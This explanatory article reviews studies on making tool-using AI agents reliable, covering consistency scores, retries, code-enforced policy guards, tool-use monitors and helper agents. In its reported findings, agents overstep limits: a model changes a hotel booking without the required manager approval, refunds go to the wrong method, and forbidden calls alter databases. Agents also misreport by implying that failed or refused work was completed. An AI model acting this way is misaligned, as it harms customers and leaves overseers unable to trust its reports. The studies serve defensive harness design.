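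These figures describe the whole system, not just the model being tested. Another language model simulates the customer, and its replies can vary after the fixed opening request. Sampling, rounding and wording may therefore differ between runs, and the simulated customer may cause some of the failures.

Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In about two-thirds of the failed runs, the agent had made at least one call that could change the records, its last tool result contained no explicit error, and its final message suggested that the work was done. A developer who read only the conversation could easily have counted these runs as successes.

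A single test can miss a frequent failure. In one task, a traveller wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy required a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs and left the booking alone in the other five. A developer who tested it once would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the problem.

Microsoft then trained the model by reinforcement learning on other tasks, using the same kind of database check as the reward. On the hotel task, the trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20 runs. The training mostly made the model repeat solutions it could already find. Across the whole test, the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446.

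Before training, each successful run cost an estimated $0.18, but the full set of runs cost $24.36 for each task that the model passed every time. Training reduced the cost per consistently passed task to $8.00, not counting the cost of the training itself.

### Does reliability improve with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

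Their reliability score averages three things: how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how accurately it predicts its own success. Part of the consistency score depends on whether repeated runs have the same outcome:

```
outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p - 1)^2
```

| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
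| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails a task gets the highest consistency score, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. A model that goes from no successes to three out of five therefore becomes more useful but scores much lower on consistency. Newer models may be succeeding only some of the time on many hard tasks that earlier models always failed, which would slow the rise in reliability. This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

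They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different sequence. This may be harmless in research, but it could break the rules of a shop that requires a lookup before any change to a customer's order.

ThinkingBox counts the tasks a model passes in all 20 runs, so consistent failure earns no credit. By this measure, some newer models have improved considerably. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, while the older GPT-5.4 passed 128. But GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 58.3%, about seven points below GPT-5.4's, so a developer choosing between them by average score would have picked the less dependable model.

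## What makes a working agent more dependable?

Choosing a more consistent model helps, but a developer can also change the program around it. The right change depends on what went wrong. For example, a shop's refund agent has to look up the order, check the refund rule, issue the refund and return JSON such as `{"refunded": true, "amount": 40}`. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and only to the original payment method.

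### Finding the fault

Four records trace a refund from the model to the customer's money: the model's raw output, the parsed call, the harness's log of tool calls and their results, and the final state of the shop's database. The earliest record with an error in it usually points to the cause:

| What the records show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The raw output contains a call, but the parsed output doesn't | Parser mismatch | Use the parser and template made for the model |
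| The raw output contains no call, and the server was enforcing the answer's schema | The mask blocked the call | Run the tools before enforcing the schema |
| The raw output contains no call, and nothing blocked one | The model skipped the tool | Force the call |
| The parsed call has an invented field | The server didn't enforce the tool's schema | Turn on strict mode |
| The log has a refund with no lookup before it | The model skipped a step | Withhold the refund tool until the lookup succeeds |
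| The log has a refund of the wrong amount | Valid but wrong argument | Calculate the amount in code |
| The log has one successful refund, but the database has none or two | A fault in the tool or the harness | Fix that software |
| The database is right, but the final JSON is wrong | The model misreported the result | Build the JSON from the tool's result |

Some faults have simpler fixes. If the model skips steps only late in long conversations, repeating the instructions near the end of the prompt may be enough. If it gets sums wrong, letting it reason before it writes the JSON may help.

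Suppose a customer paid £40 by card, and the agent left this log:

```
get_order_details(order_id="A104")
  -> total: 40, paid_with: "card", delivered: 12 days ago
submit_refund(order_id="A104", amount=40, method="gift_card")
  -> success
```

Both calls match their schemas, and the final JSON correctly reports a refund of £40. But the agent never checked the refund rule, and the money is now on a gift card. Neither strict mode nor a retry would have helped, because no check failed.

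If the agent had chosen the card, the skipped rule check would be visible only in the log, so a test of this agent should examine both the database and the log. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service test, checks the final database and a set of written statements that must also be true.

### What a retry can fix

How much a retry helps depends on whether the failures are random. Suppose 3% of refund requests always fail, perhaps because those customers have old order numbers that the schema rejects. The other 97% fail 2% of the time at random. The share that still fails after r retries is then

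```
0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02^(r + 1)
```

| Retries allowed | Requests that still fail | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.04% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.00% | 1.08 |

The first retry removes nearly all the random failures, but further retries cannot bring the failure rate below 3%. To distinguish random failures from persistent ones, a developer can resend each failed request ten times. Requests that fail every time need a different prompt, a different schema, or human handling. A useful error message can make some of them succeed because it changes the request.

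An agent can safely retry a call only until the tool runs. If a refund call times out, the shop's payment system may already have sent the money, and a second call could send it again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that prevents this by recording each call before the tool runs and not automatically repeating one whose outcome is unknown.

### What a schema check misses

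The guard also checks each proposed call against the company's policy, using rules written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. The researchers tested it on τ²-bench's shop, airline and telecom tasks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Only 17 of the 1,702 calls it stopped had arguments that broke the tool's schema.

A check on tool names would have caught several hundred more, because telecom agents kept calling tools that only the customer could use. But most of the stopped calls were validly formed but broke a rule. In 338, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and 268 involved a record that didn't belong to the customer.

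Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for similar calls that the rules would allow in place of 252 blocked calls with a wrong argument. It found one for 88 of them, and 64 of those corrections were to refund the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds, but the researchers ran it only afterwards, so they don't know how much it would help a live agent.

It is often simpler to have code supply a value than to ask the model for it. In OpenAI's example of a refund, if the program already has the order number, the refund function should take no arguments and let code supply the number. After the lookup for order A104, code also has the amount and the payment method, so the model only has to decide whether to issue the refund.

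The model still has to supply the order number for the lookup, and may invent one if the customer didn't give it. Strict mode makes every field required, but a developer can let a field contain `null`. This gives the model a valid way to leave the number blank, and the harness can then ask the customer for it.

Developers should also confirm that strict mode is on. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, the server tries to convert a schema that doesn't meet strict mode's requirements. If it can't, it makes the call without enforcing the schema and reports `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default.

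### Rules enforced in code

Strict mode doesn't control which calls the model makes or when. The harness can do that by changing the available tools at each stage:

| Stage | Available tool | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has given an order number | `get_order_details` | Force this call |
| The lookup has succeeded | `check_refund_rule` | Force this call |
| The rule allows a refund | `submit_refund` | Let the model decide |
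| The refund is in the database | None | Enforce the JSON schema |

The first stage begins only when there is an order number, because forcing the call earlier would push the model to invent one. The second stage may not need the model. OpenAI advises combining functions that always run in sequence, so the lookup function could also check the refund rule.

OpenAI's tool-choice setting can require at least one call, require a particular function, forbid calls or limit the model to some of the listed tools. The last option leaves the full list in the prompt, so the provider can still reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged prompt, which preserves the savings from prompt caching. OpenAI also suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

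A model may still write a call to a tool that isn't available, so the harness has to reject such calls. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) reports that this happened on 2.3% of turns in a system that offers tools only when code-checked conditions hold. In 78% of those cases, the model chose an available tool on its next turn. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds rules about the order of tool calls into constrained decoding, so that the model can't write a forbidden call.

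Forcing a tool call doesn't guarantee that the model will make one. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested two open models on four-step tasks, forcing one tool per step, checking each result and limiting the number of retries. In 2 of 100 runs on a loan calculation, Qwen2.5-7B used all its retries without calling the tool. A harness therefore needs a rule for stopping and reporting the failure.

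The models succeeded in at least 97% of runs even without these controls, so the experiment couldn't show much improvement. Its results on token use and speed are more informative. When the harness also required a set format for the model's plan, it used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than an unrestricted agent. Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because it had to rewrite its plan more often.

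Dhage also reports that the plan format made 98% to 100% of runs identical, up from 42% to 91% for the unrestricted agents. Part of this gain comes from a logging change, in which the harness began to record a standard version of each plan instead of the model's own wording.

### How strongly should the harness intervene?

Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the model, tasks and rules the same and varied only how much control the harness had. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) simulated projects with ten steps, such as choosing a vendor and placing an order. Over 44 messages, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. To pass, the agent had to carry out each due step exactly once, except for one that the user told it to redo, and do nothing else.

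| What the harness provided | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction on each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, and code that refused invalid steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

A checklist helped much less than an instruction that spelled out what the checklist meant for the current request. In one example, the model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. For the larger model, the advantage of refusals over instructions alone is uncertain, because it depends on counting a step as done when the model only quoted the step's code while declining. When that model reasoned on each turn, none of the differences between neighbouring rows were statistically significant.

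The 98% is weak evidence about the models themselves, because a simple program with no memory that attempted every requested step would have scored 99% behind the same code. This is still good news for developers, because code is easier to test than a model.

The refusals depend on accurate information. The harness used a model to match each message to a step. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the messages, success with refusals fell from 100% to 78%, mostly because the harness matched some messages to the wrong step. The harness then gave the agent the wrong instruction, and the agent followed it.

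An agent can also mislead the user after the harness refuses a step. With the smaller model, the agent's replies made 70 of 86 refused steps look completed. None looked completed when the harness reported the refusal to the agent in the same turn. Similarly, if the harness blocks a refund, a refund agent needs to know before it replies, so that it does not tell the customer the money is on its way.

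On τ²-bench's airline tasks, enforcing the policy in code raised Qwen3-235B's average success from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted anything the policy forbade. In another test, where the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether it was time to act, enforcing a model's judgement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success from 63% to 55%. The shop's code can safely enforce the 30-day limit because the delivery date is in the database. But deciding whether a customer's description counts as "damaged" takes judgement, and blocking refunds on that basis would also block some valid ones.

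Sankar and colleagues' guard didn't raise task success, probably because forbidden changes were rare to begin with:

| Guard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Blocks calls without explanation | 68.9% |
| Blocks calls and explains which rule they broke | 70.9% |

At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database without the guard, in 28 of 1,390 runs, but none did with it. The 1.8-point drop in completed tasks when the guard explained why it blocked a call could be chance, but the larger drop without explanations probably isn't. Agents that got no explanation often repeated the same call. One small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 actions without explanations, compared with 144 attempts at 104 actions with them. For a shop, preventing forbidden refunds may be worth a small loss in completed tasks, since a person can take over the unfinished ones.

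### Watching for clumsy tool use

Fixed stages work for processing a refund, but a coding agent can't know in advance which files it will need. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested a program that watches a coding agent and adds a message when its tool use looks unproductive. The warning signs include three identical calls in a row, an edit to a file the agent hasn't opened, and a long stretch of similar actions.

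Three models each tried to fix 90 software bugs, once without help and once with each of four kinds of help. This gave 270 unassisted runs and 1,080 assisted ones.

| Help | Bugs fixed, out of 270 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| A short reminder | 105 |
| A reminder with fixed advice | 104 |
| A reminder combined with the tool's output in JSON | 99 |
| Advice from a second model | 103 |

These differences are too small to show that any kind of help worked. With short reminders, the agents fixed 15 bugs that they had failed to fix alone, but failed on 11 that they had fixed alone. Two unassisted runs could easily differ this much.

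A judge model reviewed 2,043 of the warnings and found that 761, or 37%, were false alarms. Nearly all of these came from the detector for long stretches of similar actions, which often can't distinguish a stuck agent from a thorough one. False alarms can do harm. In a pilot run where a testing program was missing, the unassisted agent installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write code to avoid needing it and installed it only after more failures.

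The agent stopped the behaviour and made a useful change after 64% of the valid warnings from the same detectors. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages help, but the main experiment has no comparable figure for unassisted agents, which also correct themselves. In the pilot, unassisted agents repeated a call three times in total and moved on immediately each time. The pilot gives some support for reminders about longer loops. The same loop returned after 61% to 63% of detections without reminders and 35% to 50% with them, but each group had fewer than 40 detections.

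The effect on cost is also unclear, because token use fell in some settings and rose in others, and most of the changes could be due to chance. For developers who want to try this approach, short reminders are probably a better starting point than advice from a second model, since they worked at least as well and don't require another model.

### Choosing helpers from past failures

A developer can also add helper agents that prepare information for the main one. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, choose the helpers by studying how the main agent fails:

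1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone.
2. A model such as GPT-4o sorts the failures into four types, such as breaking a policy or misreading a tool's output.
3. The model chooses suitable helpers from a fixed set.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again, with the helpers adding information to its prompt before each decision.

On τ-bench, the system most often chose a memory that repeats the customer's recent messages and a helper that picks out the relevant policy rules. The table compares its average success rates over five runs with those of the better of two ordinary agents, one that reasons in text before each call and one that uses built-in tool calls.

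| Model | Airline, alone | Airline, with helpers | Retail, alone | Retail, with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 37.6% | 24.9% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.4% | 36.8% | 32.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.4% | 26.8% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4% | 29.2% | 43.5% | 44.2% |

Choosing helpers selectively seems to matter, since an earlier system that always uses all its helpers reduced Qwen3-32B's retail score from 38.0% to 26.9%. The targeted helpers also made the largest model more consistent. Its pass^5, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs, rose from 10% to 18% on airline tasks and from 21% to 27% on retail tasks.

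The gains may be smaller on new tasks, because Saeidi and colleagues chose the helpers based on failures on the same tasks they tested on. The helpers also ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which is much larger than the other three models. In retail, the gain shrank from 9.7 points for the smallest model to 0.7 for the largest, as we would expect if the gains came from the larger model's ability. But that ability can't explain the airline results, where the smallest model with helpers beat the largest model without them by 13 points.

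The helpers made the agent slower and increased its token use. With Qwen3-32B, an airline task took 91 seconds instead of 60, and a retail task took 57 instead of 49. The paper reports a token overhead of about 30%, but this is only the helpers' share of the text. The main agent also wrote more, so total token use was 2.2 to 2.3 times that of the agent that reasons in text alone. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B's average success rate was lower with the helpers, although the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 14% to 18%.
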